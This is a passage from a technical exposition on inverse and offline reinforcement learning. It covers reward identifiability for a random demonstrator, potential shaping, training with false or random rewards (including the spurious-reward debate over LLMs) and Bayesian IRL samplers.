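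The optimality assumption is also very sensitive to mistakes. An optimal agent may choose between equally good actions in any proportion, so Skalse and Abate consider only which actions occur, not how often. This leads to the same conclusion about an agent that goes right 99% of the time in every cell as about the coin flipper.

### Potential shaping

The formula V(s) − γE[V(s′)] is a case of *potential shaping*, a way of changing a reward without changing which policies are best. It starts with a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state. For each move from s to s′, it adds to the reward:

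γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole trajectory, almost all of these additions cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two Φ(s₁) terms cancel, as do the terms for every later state. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does. If the task has an end, Φ must be zero there for the final term to disappear.

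*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) proved that shaping preserves the optimal policies, and that it is the only addition to the reward guaranteed to do so when we know nothing more about the environment. For the coin flipper, the potential is Φ = −V, so the feasible rewards are the zero reward and every shaping of it.

Shaping also limits what IRL can learn from a good demonstrator. Adding the example in the table to the true reward changes three of the six numbers, but an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 behaves exactly as before.

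### Allowing for imperfect choices

Most later methods assume that the demonstrator tends to pick better actions but sometimes picks worse ones. In one common model, the agent receives a bonus for randomness at each step, equal to 1/β times the *entropy* of its choice:

entropy = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

Entropy is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. When β is large, the bonus is small and the agent nearly always takes the best action. When β is close to 0, the bonus outweighs the reward and the agent chooses almost uniformly at random.

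Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit an agent of this kind. Its probability of choosing action a is exp(β × [Q(s, a) − V(s)]), where Q and V include the bonuses from later steps. Taking logarithms and writing Q(s, a) as R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] gives:

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

They prove that V can be any function, and that for each choice of V exactly one reward produces the observed policy, as long as the policy gives every action a nonzero probability. Counting the unknowns shows why. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free. In the corridor, the reward has six numbers and the policy supplies three.

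Preferences enter the formula through log π, in the first term. If an agent with β = 1 goes right from cell 3 with probability 0.9, that term is about 2.2 higher for right than for left. The coin flipper chooses each action with probability ½, so the term is −0.69/β for every action in every cell and indicates no preference between actions. V can absorb this constant, because adding the same number to V in every state changes all the rewards by the same amount. The feasible rewards are therefore V(s) − γE[V(s′)], the same set as before.

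This assumes that the agent keeps making random choices and collecting the bonus after it reaches the goal. If the task ends at the goal instead, the reward is −0.69/β for every step before it, which offsets the bonus. An RL program that optimised this reward without the bonus would head for the goal to end the penalty. It would seem to have learned the task, but in a corridor with two exits it would take the nearer one, regardless of which held the prize.

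Another common model, *Boltzmann rationality*, uses the ordinary optimal Q-values and makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a)). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proved that this model leaves the same ambiguity as the entropy model, which is potential shaping when rewards depend only on the state and action. For any β above zero, equal action probabilities imply equal Q-values, so a coin flipper again appears indifferent.

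### Wrongly inferring indifference

A learner that fixes β above zero becomes more certain of this wrong conclusion as the log grows. Suppose it assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. Under the true reward, the agent would then go right on about 5,470 of 10,000 visits to cell 3. A coin flipper goes right on about 5,000, more than nine standard deviations too few, so the learner rejects the true reward.

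The eight-move log is too short to show this. By chance it contains five moves right and three left. These choices have a probability of 1 in 231 under the true reward with β = 1 and 1 in 256 under the zero reward, so the log slightly favours the true reward. A longer log of random moves would favour the zero reward.

A different positive value of β wouldn't help. Skalse and Abate proved that a Boltzmann learner with the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly, because the error only rescales the inferred reward. If the assumed β is half the true one, the inferred differences between Q-values are twice as large as they should be. For a coin flipper, the inferred differences are zero, so they stay zero whatever positive β the learner assumes.

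A slight preference for the optimal actions would be enough to avoid the problem. Skalse and Abate also proved that a Boltzmann learner with unlimited data finds the right optimal policies if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and takes the optimal ones most often. An agent that goes right 51% of the time in every cell meets this condition. If it goes right 49% of the time, the learner concludes that left is best everywhere. In practice, the learner would need roughly 10,000 visits to a cell to tell 51% from 50% with reasonable confidence.

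### Learning nothing when β may be zero

With β = 0, the agent chooses uniformly at random, whatever the Q-values are. This describes the coin flipper correctly, but it makes the reward impossible to infer. Any particular sequence of eight coin flips has probability 1/256 whether the goal is worth 1, the goal is worth −1, or the prize is in cell 1, so a learner given β = 0 doesn't change its beliefs about the reward.

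IRL tries to invert the function from rewards to policies. When β is positive, rewards that differ by more than shaping produce different policies. When β is zero, every reward produces the same policy, so the agent's reward can't be inferred from its policy.

When β is unknown, both explanations are possible. Under Boltzmann rationality, action frequencies depend on β multiplied by the differences between Q-values. If the actions match coin flips, this product is about zero, but the actions don't reveal which factor is near zero. The agent may have no preferences, or its preferences may not affect its actions. The learner's conclusion then depends on which explanation had the higher prior probability.

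A zero reward can look like a finished answer, but every policy earns the same return under it, so an RL program trained on it has no basis for choosing between policies. If the learner instead reports that the reward is unknown, the engineer has a reason to look for other evidence.

Several kinds of agent could have produced the log:

- An indifferent agent has nothing to gain in any cell.
- An exploring agent may want the prize badly but not yet know where it is, so it tries everything.
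- An incompetent agent may know what it wants but be unable to work out which action leads there, or have faulty controls that scramble its commands.

Their action frequencies are identical. Only further evidence could separate them, such as the explorer's behaviour after it has found the prize.

### Why consistently bad behaviour is more informative

Bad behaviour can reveal a reward if it is bad in a consistent way. For example, an agent might prefer worse actions, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(−5 × Q). In cell 3, where the Q-value is 1 for going right and 0.81 for going left, it goes left about 72% of the time. A learner that knows this rule can divide the natural logarithm of 0.72/0.28 by 5 to recover the difference of 0.19 in favour of going right. The agent does worse than the coin flipper, but its actions show where the goal is because they would be different if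 the goal were somewhere else.

As with the chess player who loses every game, the learner has to know in advance how the demonstrator chooses actions, because the same moves would also fit a sensible agent that wants to avoid the goal. If the demonstrator chooses by flipping a coin, knowing this doesn't help the learner infer the reward, because the actions don't depend on it.

### What a random log still shows

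Random actions do reveal how the environment works. Cao and colleagues estimate each transition probability by counting how often an action in a given state led to each next state. As the log grows, the estimates approach the true values, as long as every action keeps occurring in every state. In a corridor where each move always has the same result, even the eight-move log is enough to determine every transition. If moves succeeded only 90% of the time, 100 attempts at a move would usually give an estimate within about 6 percentage points of the true probability.

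An expert's log is much worse for learning the transitions. An agent that always goes right shows only three of the six, and IRL also needs to know what happens after a move to the left to compare each choice with its alternatives. Skalse and Abate found that even a small error in the assumed transition probabilities can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. An engineer could therefore use a random log to learn the transitions and a few purposeful demonstrations to learn the preferences.

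### What a second environment or discount factor adds

Even with a perfect model of a purposeful demonstrator, demonstrations can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by shaping. This ambiguity is harmless while the environment and discount factor stay the same, because all the feasible rewards then lead to the same optimal policies. Skalse and Abate proved that this guarantee fails when either changes. Even a small change can be enough, because the feasible rewards include some with very large shaping terms that cancel only under the original conditions.

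For the same reason, observing the demonstrator under changed conditions can remove the ambiguity. Suppose we add the example from the table to the corridor's true reward. The agent then loses 1.8 when it enters cell 3 and receives 3 for going right or 2 for going left. With γ = 0.9, it behaves as it would under the true reward. With γ = 0.5, the reward of 3 is worth only 1.5 one step earlier, which is less than the 1.8 lost on entry, so the agent stays out of cell 3. Under the true reward, an agent with γ = 0.5 still walks to the goal. Observing the agent with γ = 0.5 would therefore show which of the two rewards is right.

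Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two agents that follow the entropy model and share a reward. If the agents' discount factors or environments differ enough, only one reward fits both, apart from a constant added everywhere. Each agent's policy gives a formula for R that contains that agent's unknown V. Because the agents share R, the learner can set the two formulas equal and solve for both V functions.

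Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a computable test for "differ enough" and extended it to any number of demonstrators. The test is simplest when two demonstrators act in the same environment with different discount factors. For each state, the program subtracts one action's list of transition probabilities from another's. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the number of linearly independent differences is one less than the number of states. The corridor passes because it has four states, including the goal, and three independent differences, one for each cell. Knowing that the goal's reward is zero determines the constant too.

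Small errors can change the result of this test when the program must estimate the transition probabilities from data, so Rolland and colleagues provide a separate condition for that case. They also prove that in some tasks, no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward. This happens when part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, as the weather or a stock market might. A farmer's choices can't bring rain, so those choices don't reveal how much the farmer values it. The researchers therefore also study the more modest goal of finding a reward good enough to train an optimal agent in one particular new environment.

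Amin and Singh study a learner that can choose the environments. They assume that agents are optimal and that rewards depend only on the state. If the learner can set any transition probabilities, a small number of well-chosen environments is enough to recover the reward, except for its scale and an added constant. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same choices in every environment, so no experiment can distinguish them, but the difference is unimportant. A reward of zero in every state also fits every experiment, so Amin and Singh exclude it.

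None of this helps when the agent chooses its actions by flipping a coin. The method of Cao and colleagues gets its new information from the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's policies in two settings. When both policies are uniform, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If the two settings differ enough, the only solutions are then constant rewards, which give the agent no reason to prefer any action.

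The extra data therefore makes the wrong conclusion more precise. After one random log, the example in the table was still a feasible reward. With γ = 0.5, an agent with that reward would avoid cell 3, because it would lose 1.8 by entering and gain a reward worth only 1 at that point. The coin flipper keeps entering cell 3 whatever its discount factor is, so a learner with β fixed above zero rules out the example and every other feasible reward except zero. A learner with β fixed at 0 still can't rule out any reward, because its model gives the same coin flips for every reward in both settings.

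## Logged data with missing or false rewards

Offline RL can produce good policies even when the rewards in its log are false. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) often obtained good policies after replacing the true rewards with zeros, random values, or the exact opposite of the true rewards.

### A hopping robot trained on false rewards

The main example is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward as fast as possible without falling. The true reward for each time step is a bonus of 1 for staying upright, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. An attempt, called an *episode*, ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 time steps.

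The researchers took a log from a moderately skilled policy and made three copies with false rewards. One copy set every reward to 0, another replaced each reward with a random number between 0 and 1, and the third reversed the sign of the true reward. They trained ATAC, a pessimistic offline RL algorithm, on each copy and scored the learned policies by the true reward, on a scale where a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100.

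The policy that produced the log scored 44.3. ATAC scored 84.8 with the true rewards and more than 90 with each set of false rewards. Li and colleagues repeated the test with five algorithms on 30 logs, half from simulated walking, hopping and running robots and half from a robot arm. On the arm's peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with true rewards and 92% with negated ones, while behavioural cloning succeeded 58% of the time.

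On other logs, false rewards gave much worse results than true ones:

| Log | Algorithm | Cloning | True | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, moderately skilled policy | ATAC | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many different policies | ATAC | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, moderate and expert policies | ATAC | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
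| Walker2d, moderately skilled policy | CQL | 68.1 | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| HalfCheetah, random actions | CQL | 1.9 | 30.7 | 1.0 | −1.4 | −5.4 |

HalfCheetah is a running robot whose episodes always last 1,000 steps. Walker2d has two legs and, like Hopper, its episodes end when it falls.

The experiments with false rewards used some information about the true goal. For four of the five algorithms, the researchers tried up to four settings for each log and type of reward, and kept the one with the best true score in the simulator. In the logs with false rewards, they also deleted the steps in which Hopper or Walker2d fell. When they deleted the same steps but kept the true rewards, ATAC's score on the first log rose to 88.1, so the deletion may account for part of the apparent advantage of false rewards. The deletion also explains CQL's failure on Walker2d, where CQL scored only 2.1 even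 with the true rewards after the same steps were deleted.

### How pessimism can replace the reward

If a pessimistic algorithm assigns a low enough value to actions missing from the log, no logged reward, true or false, can make up for taking one. The learned policy then maximises the logged reward only among policies that stay within the data. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data the *survival instinct*.

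Staying within the data requires looking ahead, because an action that is common in the log can still lead to a situation from which the log records no further steps. A behavioral clone copies the action anyway, while a pessimistic program works backwards from that situation and avoids the action.

Each run in Hopper's log ends if the robot falls, so only runs in which it stays upright are long. In the log from the moderately skilled policy, a run's score is almost proportional to its length, so a policy that stays within the data for 1,000 steps scores well. ATAC's policies lasted more than 997 steps on average with each false reward, compared with 457 for the policy that produced the log.

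On the log from many different policies, PSPI, another pessimistic algorithm, kept Hopper upright for all 1,000 steps whether it was trained on the true rewards or on negated ones. It scored 101.4 with the true rewards and 31.0 with the negated ones, about what the robot would earn by standing still. This log contained several ways to stay upright, and PSPI needed the true rewards to choose one that moved forward.

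### The key and the lava

Li and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a 5 × 5 grid that contains a key and lava. The agent has 20 steps, and at each step it can move forward or turn. It gets a reward of +1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other step. After reaching the key, it stays there and gets no further reward.

The log has 500 episodes. In 100 of them the agent takes the best route to the key, and in the other 400 it walks into the lava. An episode ends as soon as the agent touches lava, while the successful episodes continue to step 20.

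Suppose a pessimistic program assigns a value of −5 to any action missing from the log and to any state where an episode was cut short. Adding up the rewards without discounting gives these values for the two routes:

| Rewards in the log | Route to the key | Route into the lava |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.92 | about −6 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | about 10 | below 5 |
| Negated | −0.92 | about −4 |

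The route to the key has the higher value in every row. In the experiment, the pessimistic program reached the key with each of the four kinds of reward and earned a true return of 0.92. Behavioural cloning copied the more common route and earned −1.19.

The result depends on where the recordings stopped. If the failed episodes had also continued to step 20, the data would have covered both routes in full. With negated rewards, the program would then have valued the route into the lava at about +1 and chosen it.

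### Positive data bias

The general condition is *positive data bias*. A log has this property for a set of possible reward labels if, for every reward in the set, all policies that maximise it without leaving the data have a true return within a small ε of the best possible. The formal definition also allows for policies that only approximately maximise the reward or occasionally leave the data.

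Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm then learns a nearly optimal policy from any reward in the set, as long as the log is large and covers what an optimal policy would do. Offline RL can therefore succeed if the rewards are right or the log has a strong positive bias.

Logs from an optimal policy meet the condition, because the only way to stay within the data is to act optimally. Logs from poor policies can meet it too, if the better runs last longer. The robot-arm logs had this kind of bias because the researchers ended each episode at success and marked the goal as reached. They note that the original tasks, in which successes and failures last equally long, generally have no such bias.

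One suggested way to estimate a log's bias is to train on false rewards, subtract the worst resulting score from the best possible score, and divide the best possible score by that difference. With a best possible score of 100, ATAC's results give about 12 for the first Hopper log and 1.7 for the HalfCheetah log from moderate and expert policies. The same test can show how much of an algorithm's benchmark success comes from the rewards.

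These results complicate the earlier advice to collect varied data. Wide coverage lets a program find better policies when the rewards are right, but false rewards can do more damage because the program has more behaviors to choose from while staying within the data. The data can also be biased against the behavior the engineer wants, and Li and colleagues warn that training may then fail even with the right rewards.

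### Giving unlabelled data a reward of zero

Engineers often have true rewards for only part of a log, because people must label each step by hand. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) gave every unlabelled step the lowest possible reward, which they set to zero, and trained an offline RL algorithm on all the data. In simulated locomotion, navigation and manipulation tasks, this sometimes worked better than training a separate model to predict the missing rewards.

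Their analysis weighs the error from false zeros against the benefit of more data. It identifies several situations in which the method should help:

- **The labelled steps are a random sample.** Suppose one in ten examples of each move in the corridor keeps its reward. The average reward for entering the goal falls from 1 to 0.1, and every Q-value shrinks by the same factor, so the best policy doesn't change.
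- **The unlabelled data are mediocre.** If most of the missing rewards were close to zero anyway, labelling them as zero introduces little error.
- **The unlabelled data are good and plentiful.** Adding them improves the average behaviour in the log, which is the starting point for the learned policy.
- **The task is long and labels are very scarce.** With H = 1/(1 − γ), the error from having too little data can grow with H², while the error from false zeros grows only with H. The argument needs roughly H² times as much data in total as labelled data, or 10,000 times as much when H is 100.

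Treating missing rewards as zero can do harm when the unlabelled data are not much larger than the labelled data, because the extra examples may not make up for the false zeros. Yu and colleagues reduce this problem by giving more weight to unlabelled steps with high pessimistic Q-values.

The method still relies on some true rewards. If the missing labels in the corridor were exactly those for entering the goal, every reward in the log would be zero and the rewards would not favor going right.

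### Random rewards for language models

Researchers found a similar effect in language models, which write new answers during training instead of learning from a fixed log. Normally, a checking program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues replaced this reward with several others when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500.

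| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Any answer, with probability ½ | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random and incorrect rewards improved Llama and OLMo models little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. Even the Qwen model benefited much less on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were newer than its training data. Correct rewards clearly helped more there, while the other rewards changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

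Shao and colleagues attributed much of the gain to the Qwen model's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers included such code, and these answers were more often correct. Training with random rewards raised the share to more than 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

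They suggest that *clipping*, part of the training algorithm GRPO, strengthens such habits. GRPO compares several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. With random rewards, these changes should cancel out on average. But clipping limits how far an update can raise a word's probability relative to its current value. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. This may favour whatever the model already tends to write. When the researchers removed clipping, the gains became inconsistent, with some runs improving by chance and others getting worse.

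### The dispute over the cause

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, both scored 0%. The researchers then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards gave steady gains. They also found that the untrained model did much better on MATH-500 without the official chat template, so much of the improvement there came from adapting to the prompt format.

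Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both the clipping and the memorisation explanations. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to be a useful learning signal, and report gains from random rewards on Llama models and on QwQ, another model family. In their account, a stronger model benefits more because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement.

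Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that memorised test answers can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, they used synthetic arithmetic problems to further train publicly released versions of OLMo-2 from different points in its original training.

| Point in original training | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|
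| Early in general training | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of general training | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Soon after more specialised training began | not compared here | 26.8 points |

Four of the eight runs produced most of the 26.8-point gain. Across 12 versions from the specialised stage, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the arithmetic questions with random text. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Reporting the best run makes the results look better than they are, because identifying that run requires the correct answers. Still, the difference suggests that the instruction activated skills the model already had.

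The effect of random rewards may also depend on how broad the training questions are. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that random rewards can improve a model on a narrow range of questions if it already favours the correct answers, but make it worse when the range is broad. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, describes the cause as unresolved because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

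All these explanations depend on what the model learned earlier. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. In their revised abstract, Shao and colleagues also say that the large Qwen gains from random rewards do not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

### Why an unselected random log has no substitute

In the successful cases, something besides the false rewards provided information about the goal. Hopper's episodes ended when the robot fell, competent scripts generated the robot-arm data, and the language models had already learned some mathematics.

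A long coin-flip log from the corridor contains no such information. It includes every move in every cell, so every policy stays within the data and pessimism doesn't favour any of them. If all the rewards are zero, all policies tie. If the rewards are negated, entering the goal gives a reward of −1, and the program learns to avoid it. The program also starts with an empty table of Q-values, so it has no earlier training to use.

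In a larger world, a random log covers only a small part of what an agent could do, and an agent that stays close to the log acts much like the random agent that produced it. HalfCheetah provides a test because all its episodes have the same length. Trained on random actions with true rewards, CQL scored 30.7 and IQL, another offline algorithm, scored 18.6. With false rewards, neither scored above 2.2. ATAC and PSPI scored below 3 even with the true rewards, so their results are little help in judging whether the rewards mattered.

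The log of random actions in Hopper gave a different result because the researchers had deleted falls from it. This deletion raised ATAC's score with true rewards from 5.6 to 18.8. With negated rewards, ATAC scored 30.5 after the deletion, and its policy stayed upright for 959 steps on average. Hopper would earn roughly the same score, about 30, by standing still, so the deletion had led the policy to avoid falling but not to move forward.

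We can add the same kind of information to the corridor by keeping only the runs that reach the goal in three moves. About one coin-flip run in eight does, and every move in those runs goes right. A sufficiently pessimistic program and a clone will both learn to go right from these runs, whatever the reward labels are. The agent still chose its moves by coin flip, but the person who filtered the log had to know where the goal was. An IRL program that didn't account for the filter would infer that the agent preferred to go right, when that preference belonged to the person who selected the runs.

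## Half-trained agents: inferring rewards by Bayesian inference

An agent that stops training early usually picks good actions but still makes mistakes. Bayesian IRL can infer a reward from such an agent if mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rarer than mistakes that lose little. Ramachandran and Amir introduced the method in 2007. Their learner gives every possible reward a starting probability, then updates these probabilities with each action it observes.

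### The probability of each action

The learner uses the Boltzmann model. If the reward is R, the demonstrator picks action a in state s with probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

The Q-values are the optimal ones for R, and the sum covers every action a′ available in the state. Ramachandran and Amir chose this form because it makes better actions more likely and is easy to work with. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a deeper justification. Among all choice rules that fall short of the best option by a given amount on average, the Boltzmann model has the highest entropy, so it adds no further assumption about which mistakes occur. Each average shortfall corresponds to one value of β, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β.

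Economists had long used the same formula, which they call a logit model. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of both fields, Bayesian IRL was the first IRL method to use it as a likelihood.

For two actions, dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives:

log [ P(right) / P(left) ] = β × [ Q(right) − Q(left) ]

The left side is the *log-odds* of going right. A learner that knows β can therefore infer how much the choice matters in each state from the demonstrator's error rate there.

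### The corridor with β = 10

Suppose a demonstrator with β = 10 walks the corridor, where entering the goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.9.

| Cell | Q(right) | Q(left) | Gap | Probability of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.081 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.171 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.87 |

The demonstrator makes the most mistakes in cell 1 because a step left loses the least time there. The wall blocks the move, so the agent loses only one step. In the other cells it loses two, the step left and the step back. A learner that observes these frequencies can recover the gaps. In cell 1, for example, log(0.69/0.31) is about 0.8, and dividing by 10 gives about 0.08.

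Suppose the learner sees ten visits to cell 2, with eight moves right and two left. Under the true reward, this sequence has a probability of about 0.0062. If the demonstrator is indifferent, the probability is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.0010. The data therefore favour the true reward by about 6 to 1, even though a fifth of the moves were mistakes.

If we assume the agent always chooses perfectly, any step to the left has zero probability under the true reward. A single mistake therefore rules out that reward permanently, but a reward that makes the agent indifferent to direction remains possible.

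The demonstrator's average return from cell 1 is about 0.72, and a perfect clone would get the same. A learner that infers the true reward and optimises it gets 0.81. It can do better than the demonstrator because the model treats the left steps as mistakes rather than as part of the task.

### Combining the evidence with a prior

The starting probabilities form the *prior*, P(R). Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the observed actions to give the *posterior*, the probability of each reward after seeing the data D:

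P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The learner can multiply the action probabilities because in this model each choice is independent of the others given the reward and the state.

Suppose the learner considers only three possible rewards for entering the goal (1, 0 and −1) and gives them equal prior probabilities. It first updates on the ten visits to cell 2, then on a single step right from cell 3.

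| Reward for entering the goal | Prior | After ten visits to cell 2 | After one step right from cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 76% | 92% |
| 0 | 33% | 12% | 8% |
| −1 | 33% | 12% | less than 0.001% |

The visits to cell 2 don't distinguish between 0 and −1. An agent trying to avoid the goal can still enter cell 3 and turn back, so it too is indifferent in cell 2. In cell 3, it would lose one unit of reward by stepping right, and with β = 10 it would do so only about once in 22,000 visits.

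Real applications involve infinitely many possible rewards, so the prior has to cover a continuous range. Ramachandran and Amir suggest several choices:

- A uniform prior treats all rewards within a fixed range as equally likely.
- A Gaussian or Laplace prior, which peaks at zero, suits tasks where most states have little reward.
- A Beta prior, with peaks at both ends of the range, suits planning tasks where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones.

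For adventure games, they also tested a prior under which neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards. In a dungeon, for example, it no longer matters whether a door is locked once the player has the treasure behind it. This prior gave more accurate rewards than the uniform and Gaussian ones.

A prior can also help infer rewards in states that the demonstrator never visited. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun combined a closely related model of noisy choice with a prior that states with similar features have similar rewards. They tested this method on 32 × 32 grids where the reward depended on the distance to coloured objects. From 16 or more short, noisy examples, it learned rewards that led to policies as good as those for the true reward.

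The prior still matters however long the log is. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping predict the same actions, so the log doesn't change their relative probabilities.

Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of Bayesian inference. If the learner sees the whole policy and the policy is optimal, the method returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the posterior mean because a posterior often has several peaks, and the highest may represent the others poorly.

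### Choosing a policy under uncertainty

The learner still has to choose a policy, and the best one may differ from one possible reward to another. The natural aim is to minimise the expected *loss* over the posterior, where loss is the optimal return minus the chosen policy's return. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward achieves this.

The proof uses the fact that a fixed policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, where each weight is the discounted number of times the policy collects that reward. Averaging the policy's return over the posterior therefore gives its return for the average reward. The optimal return for each possible reward doesn't depend on the policy we choose, so minimising the expected loss is the same as maximising the return for the average reward.

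For example, suppose the learner assigns a 60% probability to entering the goal being worth 1 and a 40% probability to it being worth −3. The mean reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6, so the best policy avoids the goal. A learner that used only the most probable reward would enter it.

The theorem covers several ways of combining losses from different starting states, but the proof works only when we add them up. If we care more about the worst states, a different policy may be better.

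### The PolicyWalk sampler

The posterior mean has no simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it by drawing samples. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, is a form of *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a random walk that visits each possibility in proportion to its probability. Each point on the walk is a reward function, with one number per state.

1. Start from a random reward and compute its optimal policy.
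2. Propose a neighbouring reward by changing the current one slightly.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal for the proposed reward. If not, update the policy.
4. Compare the posterior probabilities of the two rewards. If the proposed reward is more probable, move to it. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to their ratio.
5. Repeat from step 2, and average the rewards visited.

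Step 4 needs only a ratio, so the learner never has to calculate the total probability of the data. Step 3 saves time because a small change in the reward usually leaves the optimal policy the same or nearly the same.

Ramachandran and Amir also give a proof that the walk converges quickly. With N states and a uniform prior, the number of steps grows roughly as N² if the largest possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They argue that this condition is harmless because shrinking every reward by the same factor doesn't change the best policy. But with β fixed, smaller rewards describe a more random demonstrator. To keep the demonstrator equally reliable, β would have to grow in proportion to N, and the proof's limit on the number of steps would then grow exponentially. The proof also treats the denominator of the likelihood as a constant, although it changes with the reward.

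Planning is the main cost in practice. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the original approach may have to solve the planning problem thousands of times. Their algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values instead of rewards and calculates the reward from them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation rearranged, and it needs no planning. In the corridor, Q(2, right) = 0.9 and the best value in cell 3 is 1, so the reward for going right from cell 2 is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.

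### Tests on agents that fell short of optimal

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random worlds with 10 to 1,000 states, using demonstrations from two kinds of agent. One was a Q-learner whose learning rate they controlled so that it came reasonably close to the optimal policy without reaching it. The other was a planner that maximised its reward over a fixed number of steps, slightly fewer than the task required.

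PolicyWalk with a uniform prior did substantially better than Ng and Russell's method for both kinds of agent. Its inferred rewards were closer to the true ones, and the resulting policies lost less return. In a world with 16 states, samples from the posterior closely matched the set of rewards that would have led the agent to produce the same trajectory.

Neither agent follows the Boltzmann formula exactly, so the method tolerates some error in its model of the demonstrator. But both agents were nearly optimal, and the rival method does not allow for mistakes, so the results are weak evidence about agents at an early stage of training.

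Half-trained agents can also repeat the same error, whereas Boltzmann noise is independent at each step. Suppose a Q-learner stops training with a wrong estimate that makes left look best in cell 2. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will go left on every visit. The reward learner treats ten such steps as ten independent choices, which count against the true reward by more than 100,000 to 1, although they all come from one wrong estimate. Demonstrations from many states are safer than repeated visits to a few, unless the agent's errors follow a pattern across states.

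### Why exploring agents don't fit the model

Ramachandran and Amir exclude agents that are still exploring. They assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise its reward and that its policy doesn't change over time. A Q-learner can therefore serve as a demonstrator after it stops learning, but a log of its training breaks both assumptions, because the agent takes some actions to find out what they do and changes its policy as it learns.

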